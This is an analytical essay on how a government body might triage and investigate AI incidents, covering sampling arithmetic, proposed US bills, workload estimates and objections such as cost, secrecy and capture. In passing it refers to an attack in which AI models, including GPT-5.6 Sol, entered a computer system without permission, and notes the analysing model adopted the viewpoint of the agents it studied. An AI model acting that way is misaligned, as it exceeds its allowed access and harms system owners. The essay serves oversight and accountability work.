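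Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports of AI incidents in a year, of which 100 are severe. Its staff read the reports and refer 80 of the severe ones for investigation. They also wrongly refer 2% of the other 9,900, or 198, making 278 referrals in all. If each investigation takes half a person-year (three people for two months, say), the investigations take 139 person-years, 71% of which goes to incidents that were not severe.

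That is a large but plausible staff, since the American air accident investigators have about 132 posts in their aviation office. However, a ninefold surge like Japan's would require 1,251 person-years, and no government could train that many investigators in a few weeks. The staff might respond to the backlog by examining each case less carefully, as overloaded American appeal judges may have done.

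### Looking for what the sorting missed

The sorting leaves 9,722 reports that nobody investigates, and 20 of them are severe. Investigating a random 1% of these reports would be a weak check on the sorting. The sample of 97 would contain 0.2 severe incidents on average, and 82% of the time it would contain none. The body could conclude little from finding none, because that would also happen more than a third of the time if the sorting had missed 100 severe incidents instead of 20.

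The body would have to draw about 1,350 reports to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20. Fully investigating all 1,350 would take nearly five times as much work as investigating the 278 referrals. The sample therefore has to be quick to examine and should concentrate on the reports most likely to be severe.

Staff could score each report when they sort it. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed severe incidents are among the 1,000 reports that fell just short of referral. The body could randomly sample 20% of those reports and 1% of the rest, 287 in all. It would find about three of the missed incidents on average, with a 97% chance of finding at least one. A uniform random sample of the same size would find 0.6 on average.

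The guess about where the missed incidents lie could be wrong. A company might describe a grave event so mildly that its report scores near zero. The body would therefore also review a small random sample of low-scoring reports. A severe incident in that sample would show that the scoring had a serious flaw.

Random sampling is a very poor way to find rare events in raw logs. A random 1% sample of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would have contained 4.8 million transcripts and, on average, 0.04 incidents. Investigators have to search for particular behaviour instead. The Hugging Face inquiry could use a random sample of 100 messages because it was measuring how complete the records were, and a small sample can measure something common quite well.

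### Which cases the body must take

A legislature could require an investigation of every incident above a threshold, but it would have to set the threshold carefully. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the proposed FRONTIER Act, explains that the bill's strongest powers apply only to a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The Hugging Face attack caused no harm on that scale. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would probably not cover the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this bill excludes incidents during structured testing, where the attack began, and covers only systems that a company offers to others. A rule covering any model that enters a computer system without the owner's permission would have included the attack.

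Alternatively, the body could choose its own cases. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would create an investigations board inside the federal cybersecurity agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill sets criteria for selecting incidents, but a majority of the board would have to vote to open each investigation. This would keep the workload manageable, but it would also let the board avoid awkward cases, as its predecessor never reviewed the SolarWinds attack. Requiring the board to publish its reasons for each refusal would at least make such decisions visible.

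A bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a separate board with more power and independence. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. The board could compel evidence, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised scheme for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

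Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that works more like air accident investigators. Under their plan, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length, clear triggers would open an investigation, and the body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. States could also act, and Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework the Aspen Institute drew up for them.

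The workload depends heavily on which of these designs is chosen. The table uses the example of 10,000 reports and adds a *first review* of ten working days, enough to secure the evidence and establish whether the incident was severe. It assumes that half of the 80 severe referrals fall into four groups of ten, each with a common cause, and that the body fully investigates one case from each group. It also assumes that one day is enough to recognise a severe incident in the targeted sample.

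| Design | Person-years | Severe incidents examined, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigation of every referral | 139 | 80 |
| Full investigation of 70 referrals that the body chooses | 35 | 20 if it picks at random, 70 if it picks perfectly |
| First review of every referral, full investigation of the severe ones | 53 | 80 |
| The same, with like incidents grouped | 35 | 80, of which 36 get only a first review |
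| The same, with the targeted sample of other reports | 37 | About 83 |

With the mixture in the last row, the board examines more severe incidents than it would by fully investigating every referral, and does about a quarter of the work. Review is still mandatory, because every referral gets a first review whether or not the board finds it interesting. METR also saw a use for short early inquiries, which could give the public basic facts while a full investigation continued.

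When similar incidents are grouped, nine out of ten may share a cause, and an investigator who studies one case in depth could easily miss the exception. The first reviews should therefore test whether the cause found in the main case also explains the others, and anyone affected should be able to ask the review body to look again.

If cases rose ninefold, the first reviews alone would take 114 person-years. The law should specify in advance what work the body may drop. It could let the body do first reviews for only a random sample of each group until the numbers fall, with a fixed date for returning to full coverage. Without such a date, a temporary measure can last for decades, as it did with China's death sentence reviews.

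### Objections to a compulsory system

A public body would have to pay for access to AI models as well as salaries. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The body would want to use another developer's model, or several, which would cost more.

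Few incidents will produce that much data. As in the earlier example of 1,000 official decisions, the expense is justified only where a missed error would do more harm than the cost of finding it. Correcting a fault in a widely used model can protect everyone who depends on it, so reviewing an AI incident can do more good than reviewing a court case, where a corrected verdict helps one prisoner.

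Companies also have some reason to worry about secrets. Anthropic argues that details of its safety work could help malicious people or competitors. Investigators can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the evidence on the company's premises reduces this danger, and Arnold and Llerena would protect some confidential information by statute. An investigator could keep technical details secret and still report what happened. Four rival companies have already accepted some outside access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models in the exercise that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

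A harder problem is that companies may stop looking for incidents if every one they find triggers an investigation, much as the veterans' appeals board seems to have overlooked errors that would have lowered its accuracy rate. The law could bar fines based on honest reports, as the Australian committee proposed, and make the penalty for concealment large enough to offset the low chance of discovery.

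Courts could also count missing evidence against a company. The Law Commission of England and Wales proposed in October 2026 that, in some cases where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, courts should presume a product defective unless the company shows otherwise. If that presumption applied to AI systems whose logs were missing, companies would have a strong reason to keep the logs.

The last worry is capture, in which investigators come to serve the companies they examine. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports concern among researchers that the laboratories could influence reviews by controlling access and publication. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it needs an invitation to do them. A legal right of entry would remove that dependence, and a levy on all developers could pay for the kind of computing that OpenAI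 supplied in August. Investigators might still hope for a job at the company later, so the body would also need to limit such moves and change its staff regularly. Even then, a second team should occasionally reinvestigate a closed case from the preserved evidence.
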